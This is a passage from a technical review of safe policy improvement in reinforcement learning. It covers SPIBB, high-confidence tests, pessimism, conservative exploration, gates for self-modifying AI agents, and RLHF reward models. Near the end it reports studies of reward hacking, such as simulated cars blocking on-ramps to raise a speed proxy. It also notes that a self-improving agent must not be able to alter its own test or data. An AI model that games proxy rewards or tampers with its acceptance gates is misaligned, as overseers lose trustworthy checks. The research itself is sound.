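The more recent methods don't offer a general guarantee for neural networks over long sequences of decisions either. The abstention algorithm of Sawarni and colleagues (2025) needs no table of states, and its learned rule doesn't have to be able to reproduce the baseline, because the algorithm leaves unclear cases to the baseline. But it handles only single decisions. The methods of Engelen and colleagues (2025) and Galesloot and colleagues (2026) handle sequences, but they keep SPIBB's finite table of states and add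 assumptions about what the user knows in advance.

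## How much improvement can a no-degradation guarantee allow?

The possible gain depends mainly on what the log contains. If the baseline already takes the right actions some of the time, a cautious method can improve on it greatly. If the best action is missing from the log, the possible gain under any algorithm depends on how much loss the guarantee permits.

### From 0.1% success to near certainty

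Suppose a task has ten steps and two actions at each step. A wrong action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and ten right actions earn a reward of 1. The baseline picks the right action half the time, so it succeeds in 0.5¹⁰ of episodes, or about 0.1%.

In a log of 100,000 episodes, half of the remaining episodes end at each step. About 195 reach the tenth step, and roughly 98 of those include the right action at that step. Both actions therefore have more than 20 records in every state, so SPIBB with a threshold of 20 can change all ten decisions. In the estimated model, wrong actions are worth 0 and right ones are worth more, so the new policy takes the right action every time and its success rate rises to 100%.

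SPIBB's theorem certifies nothing useful at such a low threshold, but a high-confidence test can certify most of this gain. HCPI would train on 20,000 of the episodes, which contain about 20 complete successes, and test the resulting policy on the other 80,000. A successful test episode has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and all others count as 0. The weighted returns average 1, with a variance of 1,023. With δ = 0.05, the t-test subtracts about 0.19 from the average. The concentration inequality, the strictest test, subtracts about 0.43 but still certifies a success rate of about 57%, compared with the baseline's 0.1%.

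With a smaller log of 4,000 episodes, SPIBB would typically have enough records to correct the first seven steps and would copy the baseline on the last three. Its success rate would be 0.5³, or 12.5%, which is still 128 times the baseline's.

### Combining parts of different runs

Most of the evidence about the early steps comes from episodes that failed later. A method that plans in an estimated model can still use these episodes, because it learns from each step separately. It can then combine steps from different episodes, which researchers call *stitching*, and produce a better result than any episode in the log.

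Suppose a courier firm has two drivers. One always takes a fast road to a bridge and a slow road after it, while the other does the reverse. Each fast road takes 10 minutes and each slow road 30, so every recorded trip takes 40 minutes. The log has plenty of data on both fast roads, so a planner can join them into a 20-minute trip that neither driver has made.

Stitching fails if the runs have no state in common, as when the drivers use different bridges. It also fails if the recorded state leaves out something important. Suppose the second driver takes the slow road to the bridge because that road has the only petrol station. If the log records only that a van is at the bridge, the planner will join the two fast roads and the van will run out of fuel. Importance sampling avoids this error because it reweights whole runs, and no run in the log takes both fast roads. For the same reason, it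 could not certify that route even if the route worked.

Each part of the new route must also appear often enough in the data. In a twenty-step version of the earlier task, about one episode in 500,000 would reach the last step. SPIBB would need around 20 million episodes to have 20 records of each action there.

Some cautious methods prevent large gains even when data are plentiful. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) analyses methods that penalise any departure from the policy that collected the data, regardless of how many records support the change, and notes that they may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited data. In the ten-step task, if such a penalty kept the probability of the right action from rising above 0.6 at each step, the success rate would be at most 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. SPIBB avoids this problem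 because it stops restricting an action once that action has enough records.

### The limit on untried actions

Suppose the baseline always takes an action that has a reward of 0.6, so the log contains no other action. A second action has a reward of 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. Both worlds produce the same log, so no method can use the data to distinguish them.

If the new policy takes the untried action with probability p, it gains 0.4p in the good world and loses 0.6p in the bad one. A guarantee that allows a loss of at most ζ requires 0.6p ≤ ζ. The gain in the good world is therefore at most

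0.4p ≤ (0.4 / 0.6) × ζ = ⅔ ζ

With ζ = 0.03, the policy can take the untried action at most 5% of the time, for a gain of at most 0.02, while switching completely would gain 0.4. With ζ = 0, the policy can't try the action. Neither a better algorithm nor a longer log from the same baseline would change these limits.

The failure probability δ allows a little more average gain. In the bad world, a method may exceed the limit on a fraction δ of logs, so it could switch completely to the untried action on those logs. With δ = 0.05, its average gain in the good world could then reach 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.039. About half of this comes from the 5% of logs where it switches completely, and on the other 95% the gain is still at most 0.02.

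In the Bayesian version of the guarantee, δ can matter much more, because the probability is taken over possible worlds instead of repeated logs. If the user gives the bad world a 4% chance, a complete switch satisfies a δ of 5%. At 6%, the 5% cap on the untried action applies again. The log is equally likely in both worlds, so it can't be used to decide which figure is right.

Outside knowledge can relax the limit if it links the untried action to actions in the log. Suppose the untried action is sending calls to a new helpline desk, and the company knows that the desk's staff are at least as good as an existing team that solves 50% of its calls. The worst possible loss is then 0.1 per call instead of 0.6. With ζ = 0.03, the company can send 30% of calls to the new desk, for a gain of up to 0.12. If the existing team solved 57%, the company could switch completely. But the guarantee now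 depends on the company being right about the new staff, which the log can't be used to check because it contains none of their calls.

Most real actions fall between these extremes, with a few records each. Cheng and colleagues' second theorem for ATAC compares the new policy with the best one, and its bound is also weaker when the log covers the best policy poorly.

### Weak and strong baselines

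Laroche and colleagues measured the trade-off between caution and gain on randomly generated decision problems. Each state had four actions, each action could lead to four next states, and the only reward was for reaching a distant final state. They set the baseline's value at a fraction η of the way from a uniformly random policy's value to the optimum. They generated logs of 10 to 2,000 runs and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. Their main text gives the number of states as 50, but an appendix gives 25.

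With a weak baseline (η = 0.1), unconstrained learning and the reward-adjusted learner had the best average performance and were also the safest. The SPIBB methods were too cautious on small logs but caught up on larger ones. SPIBB's restriction reduced the gain without making the policies safer.

With a strong baseline (η = 0.9), the relaxed variant of SPIBB had the highest average score, followed by the reward-adjusted learner and then ordinary SPIBB, with unconstrained learning close behind. In the worst 1% of runs, only the SPIBB methods met the researchers' lenient safety standard, which accepted scores as low as −0.5 on a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the optimum. At η = 0.9, a score of −0.5 means a loss equal to 5% of the gap between a random policy and the optimum.

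This scale exaggerates the contrast between the two cases. A uniformly random policy scores −η/(1 − η), which is −0.11 with the weak baseline and −9 with the strong one. Unconstrained learning could hardly look unsafe against the weak baseline, because even a random policy scores only slightly below it.

The two baselines also differed in coverage. The weak baseline acted almost at random, so its logs contained many examples of every action, while the strong baseline rarely took actions with low estimated value. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the danger came from having more to lose and how much from having less data on the alternatives. The earlier grid test with randomly collected data suggests that coverage matters by itself.

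### Penalising uncertain actions or restricting them

Scholl and colleagues divide safe policy improvement methods into two groups. Penalising methods lower the estimated value of uncertain actions and then optimise the policy without restriction. This group includes the reward-adjusted learner, DUIPI and R-MIN, which gives the worst possible value to every action with too few records. Restricting methods, such as the SPIBB family, limit how far the policy can move towards uncertain actions, however high their estimated value.

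In the earlier four-action example, action B had an estimated value of 1.2, based on 200 records. Action C had an estimated value of 2.0, based on eight records, but its true value was only 0.5. SPIBB's policy was worth 0.96, compared with 0.86 for the baseline.

A penalising method might subtract κ divided by the square root of the number of records from each score. With κ = 3, C's score falls to 0.94 and B's to 0.99, so the method always chooses B and earns 1.2. That is a gain of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for SPIBB. With κ = 2, C still scores higher than B, so the method always chooses C and loses 0.36. The right penalty therefore gives a larger gain than SPIBB's restriction, but a slightly smaller one causes a large loss.

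Scholl and colleagues found a similar pattern on the random problems when the baseline was strong, and on the Wet Chicken river. Penalising methods generally had the highest averages, especially with large logs. Restricting methods generally had the best 1%-CVaR, mainly with small logs. As the logs grew, DUIPI had a better CVaR than the restricting methods on the random problems, but it did badly on the river.

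The researchers tuned every method for performance on these benchmarks, which makes methods that need a well-chosen penalty look better than they would without tuning. For the reward-adjusted learner, the best κ was 0.05 on the random problems and 2 on the river, where rewards are larger.

### Does caution lower or raise average performance?

These results could mean that caution reduces gain. SPIBB did worse than unconstrained learning when the baseline was weak and the logs were small, and restricting methods usually had lower averages than penalising ones. The two-world example shows that some of this loss is unavoidable, because a guarantee that protects against the bad world also rules out most of the gain in the good one.

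But the same experiments also support the view that caution can improve average performance. In Scholl and colleagues' tests, several methods designed for safety had higher averages than unconstrained learning. The researchers suggest that taking uncertainty into account may help average performance as well as safety. In Laroche and colleagues' tests, SPIBB also had a slightly higher average than unconstrained learning when the baseline was strong.

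Both readings can be true because caution prevents a method from using actions that really are better, but also keeps lucky samples from misleading it. Which effect is larger depends on how often a rarely recorded action with a high estimate is actually good. Many alternatives improve on a weak baseline, but a strong baseline already takes most of the good actions, so a high estimate for another action is more likely to be an error.

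Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble the second case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and a log can provide reliable evidence about only a few policies. An unconstrained learner will therefore overestimate some policies and probably select a bad one. This argument rests on plausibility rather than measurement, and it is weaker when the current policy is poor.

For single decisions, Sawarni and colleagues show that caution does not have to slow learning much. They prove that their abstention algorithm approaches the best rule in its class at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, even if a coin toss replaces every abstention. In their tests with at least 1,000 records, the safe version of the algorithm had the largest average gain among the policies that passed the safety test. The plain learner did better on the smallest logs, where the safety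 test already protected against bad updates, so extra caution in choosing the candidate was less useful.

### The case for pessimism

The theoretical argument for caution starts from an asymmetry between two kinds of error. Suppose a learner picks the policy with the highest estimated value. Buckman and colleagues prove that its shortfall from the best policy is at most

min over policies [ shortfall of that policy + its underestimate ] + max over policies [ overestimate ]

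The first term is small if the value of at least one good policy is estimated accurately. The second is small only if the learner doesn't greatly overestimate any policy, because one large overestimate can determine which policy it chooses, so plain learning needs informative data on every policy. Pessimism removes the second term by scoring each policy at its lowest plausible value, and so needs good data on only one good policy.

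This protection can limit improvement. Buckman and colleagues vary the degree of pessimism from 0 (plain learning) to 1 (full pessimism). Raising it to 1 removes the overestimation term but doubles the allowance for uncertainty about the good policy. They conclude that the best setting generally lies between the extremes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value might be high.

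### Is pessimism optimal?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, challenged the claim that pessimism is the optimal way to learn from a fixed log. They studied the simplest case, a single choice among several actions, with a fixed number of records for each. Their rules choose the action with the highest

estimated reward + α / √(number of records)

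The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when α is positive, and greedy when α is zero. A greedy rule uses the estimates without adjustment.

The researchers measured *regret*, the average shortfall from the best action. Apart from a logarithmic factor, all three rules have the same worst-case regret, which is proportional to one over the square root of the number of records for the least-recorded action. Regret can depend entirely on that action, and no rule can make up for the missing information. Worst-case regret is therefore not a reason to prefer pessimism.

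They also prove that, for any rule, there are problems on which another reasonable rule's regret is smaller by an arbitrarily large factor. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each. A rule biased towards the first action does better on one problem and worse on the other, and an unbiased rule can't match the better of the biased rules on both problems.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the error rates in its proof are tiny. One action has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, with noise of standard deviation 1. With 100 records of each, the unbiased rule picks the wrong action in fewer than one log in a trillion. The biased rule can err many times less often, but the difference would be too small to notice.

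The rules differ more when some actions have many records and others few. Pessimism does well if at least one good action has many records, while optimism does well if all the actions worse than some good one have many records, because the good action then stands out as uncertain. Xiao and colleagues confirmed both cases in simulations with 100 actions. Optimism did better when the log contained very few examples of the best actions and many of the rest.

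The conditions for pessimism are easier to meet. Suppose there are ten actions, and five of them, chosen at random, have unlimited records while the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues' formula gives pessimism a better regret bound than optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. In their simulations, pessimism also soon performed best on nearly every problem as the number of actions grew. A competent baseline should strengthen this advantage, since it tends to record good actions more often than random selection would.

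Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that divides a rule's regret by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. By this measure, pessimism is close to optimal, while greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the criterion gives less weight to regret when the best action has few records, which is where pessimism performs badly.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) reaches a more favourable result by considering only problems where the best action makes up at least a fraction 1/C of the data on average. This excludes problems where the data almost never contain the best action. Under this restriction, for any C of 2 or more, pessimism has the best possible worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor.

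### Why the baseline comparison favours pessimism

Regret measures the distance from the best action, whereas a safe policy improvement guarantee concerns the distance from the baseline. For that comparison, the three rules are not equivalent. Suppose every estimate is within a margin b of the truth, with a separate b for each action. If a pessimistic rule chooses action j, then for every other action i,

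true reward of j ≥ true reward of i − 2bᵢ

Buckman and colleagues prove a version of this result, and Xiao and colleagues give a short derivation. The loss relative to action i depends only on how well the log covers i. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that i can be any reasonably good action with a narrow margin, even if it isn't the best.

If i is the baseline's usual action, this inequality is a safe policy improvement guarantee with ζ = 2bᵢ. With four actions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records of the baseline's action, Xiao and colleagues' margins give a ζ of about 0.06. This figure would be the same even if the log contained only one record of each of the other three actions.

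A greedy rule lacks this protection because its possible loss is the baseline action's margin plus the margin of the action it chooses, which may have only one record. The two rules' equal worst-case regret therefore doesn't mean they are equally safe to deploy.

### When average performance is the goal

Several later papers object to pessimism because they measure success differently. They assume that problems come from a known distribution, called a *prior*, and aim to minimise average regret over it. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls relying on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" for this purpose. Its proposed algorithm directly minimises an upper bound on average regret, and the paper reports better results than earlier methods.

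*Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) similarly argues that a greedy choice is better than a pessimistic one for average performance. In simulations from *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), a greedy policy did outperform a pessimistic one on average. But the test problems were drawn from the prior itself, the most favourable case for a method that relies on one.

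A good prior can prevent many of the bad switches that pessimism is meant to prevent. In the earlier helpline example, five successes in five calls made a desk with a true success rate of 60% look better than the general team's 80%. Suppose the company's prior is equivalent to ten earlier calls with six successes. Five more successes raise the estimate to 11/15, or 73%, so a greedy rule keeps the general team. If the company instead considers every success rate equally likely beforehand, the estimate is 6/7, or 86%, and the greedy rule wrongly switches to the desk.

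Even with a correct prior, the greedy rule doesn't limit how much worse than the baseline a policy can be. In the two-world example, suppose the good world is 70% likely. Switching to the untried action has an expected gain of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the greedy rule switches completely and has a 30% chance of losing 0.6.

The percentile criterion also maximises expected value, but only among policies that satisfy the guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.03, it allows the untried action only 5% of the time, which gives an expected gain of 0.005. The guarantee therefore reduces expected reward by 0.095, but also reduces the possible loss from 0.6 to 0.03.

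## Can a series of small certified improvements add up to a large one?

The limits on improvement described so far apply to a single log. But a company that deploys a certified policy can record what happens under it, make that policy the new baseline and train another from the new data. Each round then starts from a better policy and a different log.

### How the data change with the policy

In the earlier ten-step task, where a single mistake ends the episode, SPIBB could correct only the first seven steps from a log of 4,000 episodes. The new policy always gets through those steps, so all of its next 4,000 episodes reach step eight. From step eight on, it copies the baseline's random choices, so the second log has about 2,000 records of each action at step eight, 1,000 at step nine and 500 at step ten. A second round of SPIBB can therefore correct the last three steps and raise the success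 rate from 12.5% to 100%.

The two rounds use 8,000 episodes, whereas a single round would need about 20,000. In the twenty-step version, three rounds of 4,000 episodes would replace a single log of about 20 million episodes.

Splitting a change into several rounds also reduces the number of test runs the high-confidence test needs when each run is long. In the earlier fifty-step example, certifying the full change in one round with 80% power would take about 1.4 million runs. If the company makes the same change in four equal parts and collects new data after each, the four tests need about 17,000 runs in total.

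However, the loop only works if the policy keeps trying different actions. After the first round of the ten-step task, the policy always takes the same action in the first seven steps, so the next log has no data on the alternatives there. If an unlucky sample had led SPIBB to drop a good action, later logs would have no data with which to correct the mistake. The company could add the old log to the new one, but SPIBB's proof requires data collected by the current baseline, whereas HCPI can combine logs from different policies.

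### Paying for exploration

In the two-world example, the baseline never tried the second action, and a permitted loss of 0.03 allowed the new policy to take it only 5% of the time. After 1,000 decisions, though, the log has about 50 records of that action, enough to show which world is real. With a permitted loss of zero, the company could not try the action and would never find out. In the good world, the next policy can switch completely and gain 0.4, while in the bad world, the company loses 0.03 per decision for one round and then stops taking the action.

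SPIBB doesn't explore in this way, because it copies the baseline's probability of zero for any untried action. A company that uses it has to add the exploration separately.

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) study how to explore within a limit on losses in a *bandit* problem, which is a repeated choice among several actions with no changing state. They require total revenue to stay above a baseline level at all times, whereas earlier work required this only at one fixed time. They prove that their algorithm is almost optimal when rewards are randomly generated.

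*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes how conservative bandit algorithms choose actions. In each round, an ordinary exploring algorithm proposes an action, and the conservative algorithm takes it if the revenue constraint would still hold. Otherwise, it follows the baseline. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the user sets the fraction of the baseline's performance that the algorithm may lose.

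Suppose the helpline's baseline solves 80% of calls and the company allows a loss of 5% of that, or 0.04 per call. A call sent to an untried desk could lose up to 0.8, so the algorithm must handle 19 calls with the baseline before it can explore on the twentieth. If the new desk solves nothing, the algorithm can send it about 50 of the first 1,000 calls. Any calls the desk does solve count towards the total solved and allow more exploration.

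This constraint applies to the running total, not to each policy. After 10,000 calls at the baseline's level, the algorithm could send more than 500 calls in a row to a desk that solves none. A safe policy improvement guarantee with a small ζ would not allow that policy.

Sequences of decisions are harder because, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the allowance for exploration. An exploratory action can leave the system in a bad state where even the baseline earns little for a while.

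### How large a step can theory guarantee?

A separate line of research guarantees improvement by keeping each new policy close to the one that collected the data. It starts from a formula by Kakade and Langford (2002), which *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates:

V(new) − V(old) = [ 1 / (1 − γ) ] × average of A(s, a) under the new policy

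The *advantage* A(s, a) is the extra return from taking action a once in state s and then following the old policy. The average covers the states that the new policy would visit, but the data come from the old policy. Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* therefore mixes only a small share of a new policy into the old one, so that the resulting policy visits states similar to those the old policy visits.

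*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, extends this idea beyond mixtures. Its theorem, as restated in *JKO-GRPO* (2026), is

V(new) ≥ V(old) + L / (1 − γ) − [ 4εγ / (1 − γ)² ] × D

L is the new policy's average advantage in the states that the old policy visits, and ε is the size of the largest advantage. D is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies in any state. At γ = 0.99, the coefficient of D is 39,600ε.

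Such a large penalty allows only tiny steps. Suppose every state offers two actions, one of which always earns more, and the choice doesn't affect later states. The old policy picks each action half the time. The update with the highest guaranteed gain raises the better action's probability from 50% to about 50.13%. Each further update closes about 1/396 of the remaining distance to 100%, so reaching 99% takes around 1,550 updates. Switching entirely to the better action in one step would have been safe here, but the theorem must also hold in environments where a small policy change leads to much worse states.

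The theorem also assumes the advantages are known exactly. When they are estimates, the bound in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries* subtracts twice the largest error from the average advantage. In the first update of this example, the average advantage is about 0.25% of ε, so the estimates would have to be accurate to within about 0.13% of ε to guarantee any gain.

### What faster algorithms give up

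Practical algorithms take larger steps and lose the guarantee. *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that TRPO in practice limits the average divergence between the old and new policies, whereas the theorem uses the largest divergence in any state. A policy can therefore change completely in a state it rarely visits.

*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) replaces even this limit with *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability beyond a set range. With a range of 20%, the incentive to raise a probability of 50% ends at 60%. The step from 50% to 60% is about 80 times larger than the guaranteed one. The probability can still rise above 60%, because training on other states also changes the network. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping is "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee".

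Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, tried to recover a guarantee for this kind of algorithm. In their first theorem, each update can multiply an action's probability by any factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. The new policy is the one with the highest average advantage within those limits. If the environment is finite, the starting policy gives every action some probability and the advantages are exact, no update lowers the policy's value and the sequence converges to the best policy.

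With C = 1.2, the two-action example reaches 99% in 18 updates instead of 1,550. The steps can be larger because the theorem covers updates that optimise each state separately, so the average advantage is never negative in any state. That is enough to prevent a loss at any step size. A neural network can't optimise states separately.

Another theorem covers policies trained with a *world model*, a learned simulation of the environment. It guarantees that the true gain is at least the gain in the model minus an error ζ, which depends on how well the model predicts rewards and transitions under the old policy. The theorem also requires that every action's probability grow by less than a factor of 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can rise from 50% to at most 50.5%, so even a 10% clipping range is too wide. If the largest increase is a factor of 1.005 and episodes last 1,000 steps, ζ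 is about 300,000 times the model's combined prediction error.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, adds the model's prediction errors to PPO's clipped objective. Delgrange and colleagues first tested it in a small maze with two corridors. Moving up brought a large reward at the end of one corridor and a much larger penalty at the end of the other. PPO's network failed to distinguish the two end points, so its policy always moved right and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI learned to tell them apart and earned about 8.

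They then compared DeepSPI with PPO and DeepMDP, a method that trains a similar model but doesn't clip its effect on the policy. The tests used 57 Atari games, modified so that the previous action repeated 30% of the time. DeepSPI had the best overall scores, but the tests didn't check whether each update avoided a loss. A variant that trained its policy inside the world model, which is closer to the second theorem, had a lower median score than PPO and DeepMDP.

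### Several steps from one log

Several small steps might help even without new data. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained chains of up to four policies from a single log. The first policy stays close to the logged actions, and each later one stays close to the policy before it. They prove that two such steps can reach policies that no single step can.

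On nine D4RL walking and running tasks, one-step and four-step training performed similarly when the limit on total change was small, with average scores of 66.6 and 69.1. With a moderate limit, one-step training fell to 41.9, while four-step training rose to 79.9. With the largest limits, the scores were 19.3 and 41.4. Four-step training was therefore less sensitive to a badly chosen limit, although it also failed on many tasks when the limit was very large.

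The gain may not come from moving the reference point at each step. In a separate comparison, keeping later policies close to the first policy instead of the one before gave an average score 0.73 points higher. The chain also can't add coverage, because every policy in it depends on the same log. Choi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chain's improvement, but it depends on the unknown error in the chain's estimated returns, so a user couldn't compute it as a certificate.

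### Twenty certificates in a row

Each round of certified improvement can add a permitted loss (ζ = 0.02) and a chance of error (δ = 0.05). Over twenty rounds, the permitted loss totals 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so the helpline could fall from solving 80% of calls at the first desk to 40%, even if all twenty certificates were correct.

Some of the certificates may also be false. If each has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false certificate in twenty rounds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real figure can be much lower, because a false certificate requires a bad candidate as well as a misleading sample.

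The company can reduce the failure probability with a moderate increase in runs. If it plans twenty rounds, it can use δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025 in each, which keeps the total chance of a false certificate at or below 5%. A t-test then needs about 2.2 times as many runs as a single test at 5% for the same power. If the number of rounds is unknown, the company can use δ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)] in round k, which adds up to at most 0.05 however many rounds there are. By round 20, this schedule requires about 3.3 times as many runs as a single test at 5%.

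Reducing the permitted loss ζ requires far more data. To keep the total loss over twenty rounds at 0.02, each round could lose only 0.001. SPIBB's required count grows with 1/ζ², so SPIBB would need 400 times as many records per state-action pair in every round.

Comparing every new policy with the original baseline limits the total loss to one ζ, as long as the certificates hold. But it doesn't protect later gains. If the helpline has improved from 0.80 to 0.95, a new policy at 0.78 would still pass. The company can prevent this by also testing each new policy against the current one.

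The old log also becomes less useful as the policy moves away from the original. The company could keep collecting new data by leaving 5% of calls to the original rule. With the current policy at 0.95, this would lower the average solve rate by 0.0075, but it would show whether a change in performance came from the policy or from different callers.

### Drift in drug trials

Medical researchers have studied the same problem in *non-inferiority trials*, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. The permitted difference, called the margin, plays the role of ζ. If drug B replaces A and drug C is then compared only with B, small losses can add up over several generations of drugs, which researchers call *bio-creep*. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin partly on the original comparison with a placebo, which is similar to keeping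 the original baseline policy.

*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of four successive trials of treatments that were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard. When all patients took their assigned treatment, the treatment that was 10% less effective had a 2% chance of acceptance. When 30% of the patients in each group switched to the other treatment, the one that was 40% less effective had a 7% chance of becoming the standard.

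Switching makes the two groups look more alike, so a worse treatment is more likely to pass. The same could happen if the helpline tested a new routing rule on live calls and staff sometimes overrode the software. Suppose the new rule is worse by 0.05, but 30% of the calls in each group follow the other group's rule. The measured difference is then 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is within the permitted loss.

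In simulations, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, found that bio-creep was rare unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. These simulations suggest that violated assumptions can be a greater danger than the nominal error rate.

Software makes repeated testing easier, because manufacturers can propose software updates much more often than new drugs. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated a series of updates to medical prediction software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that compared each update with either the original or the current version at a fixed significance level. Policies that controlled errors across the whole series reduced bio-creep without rejecting many more of the useful updates.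 These policies' guarantees assume that the patient population and data source stay constant, which is unlikely over years of use.

### Agents that modify themselves

Some AI agents now improve by editing their own instructions, memory and tools. Each edit creates a new policy, which replaces the current one only if it passes a *gate*. The idea goes back to the *Gödel machine* (2003), a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are rarely possible for systems that learn from noisy data.

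Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test. The test requires strict improvement over the current version, so no permitted losses can accumulate. A shrinking δ puts a fixed limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The agent must not be able to alter the test, the test data or the record of how much of δ it has used.

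Their main experiment adjusted a numerical integration program in 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. The researchers knew the true quality of every setting. A quick screening test alone accepted at least one harmful change in 76.5% of the series. The full gate made no false acceptances, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test in every round, with no shrinking δ, also made no errors and used slightly fewer evaluations.

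In a second set of simulations, the shrinking δ reduced the share of series with errors from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.20%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the final performance was worse in all four settings, partly because later tests miss more real improvements. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations, the test's power was 28.7% at δ = 0.05 but 4.6% at the level used for the tenth attempt.

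Wu, Yin and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier, with only two attempts. It accepted the first update, which raised accuracy on separate images from 65.4% to 77.4%. It rejected the second, which had looked slightly better in development but showed no gain in the confirmation test. Two attempts are too few to estimate how often the gate would make mistakes over a long series.

A less strict approach limits the proportion of accepted updates that are harmful instead of the chance of accepting even one. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, built such a gate, called TRUST. They tested it on language-model agents that answered questions or wrote code, using three benchmarks and two models. They gave each agent 30 rounds to improve and repeated every experiment five times.

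The table compares TRUST with a greedy gate, which accepts any update that raises the validation score, and with PACE, which controls the error in each round separately. The figures are averages over the six benchmark-model combinations.

| Gate | Final gain (percentage points) | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Largest fall during the series (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
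| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The greedy gate accepted many bad updates but finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, and its final score was higher in two of the six cases. In these tests, statistical gating helped mainly by avoiding temporary losses.

Two versions of the gate from *Statistical Gödel Machines* accepted only three updates in 1,800 rounds. One version uses a concentration inequality. Even with all 200 validation examples and δ = 0.025, it subtracts 19 percentage points from the observed gain, so only a very large improvement could pass.

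TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its experimental results. With the settings used in these experiments, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit the number of smaller losses. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding its right size from the data.

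Edits can also change the tasks that an agent encounters later. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects its tests for this shift, but doesn't prove that the combined system is safe.

A fixed limit on lifetime errors can eventually stop improvement. Wu, Yin and colleagues prove that if δ shrinks in this way and the evidence from each attempt has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of accepted updates is finite. To keep improving, the agent would need tests that can provide stronger evidence over time, for example by using more data.

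## Does the guarantee survive when rewards are learned from human preferences?

All the methods so far assume the recorded reward measures what the user wants. For a chat assistant, nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers learn a reward from people's choices between answers. A new policy can therefore be correctly certified as no worse under the learned reward and still be worse by what people wanted.

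### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe it, developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model:

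P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + e^−(score of A − score of B) )

People should prefer A to B 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Without restraint, this makes the answers worse, so developers subtract from the score a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

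The prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the model before reinforcement learning is the baseline policy. The learned score is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the reward people really want.

Certifying an improvement in the proxy reward takes little data. Developers can generate new answers in private and score them automatically, so they need neither importance weights nor live users. With 4,000 scored answers and δ = 0.05, a t-test gives a lower confidence bound only 0.026 standard deviations below the average. But this test provides no information about the true reward unless the two rewards are linked.

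### A link through correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base such a link on the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured on the baseline's behaviour. A proxy can have a high correlation there and still fail badly elsewhere. One of their traffic simulations used average speed as the proxy for short journeys, which is reasonable for ordinary driving. A policy trained on this proxy made self-driving cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars on the ramps stood still. The researchers call this *reward hacking*, which they define as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the baseline.

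Their theorem limits the damage by measuring how far the new policy has moved from the baseline:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ]

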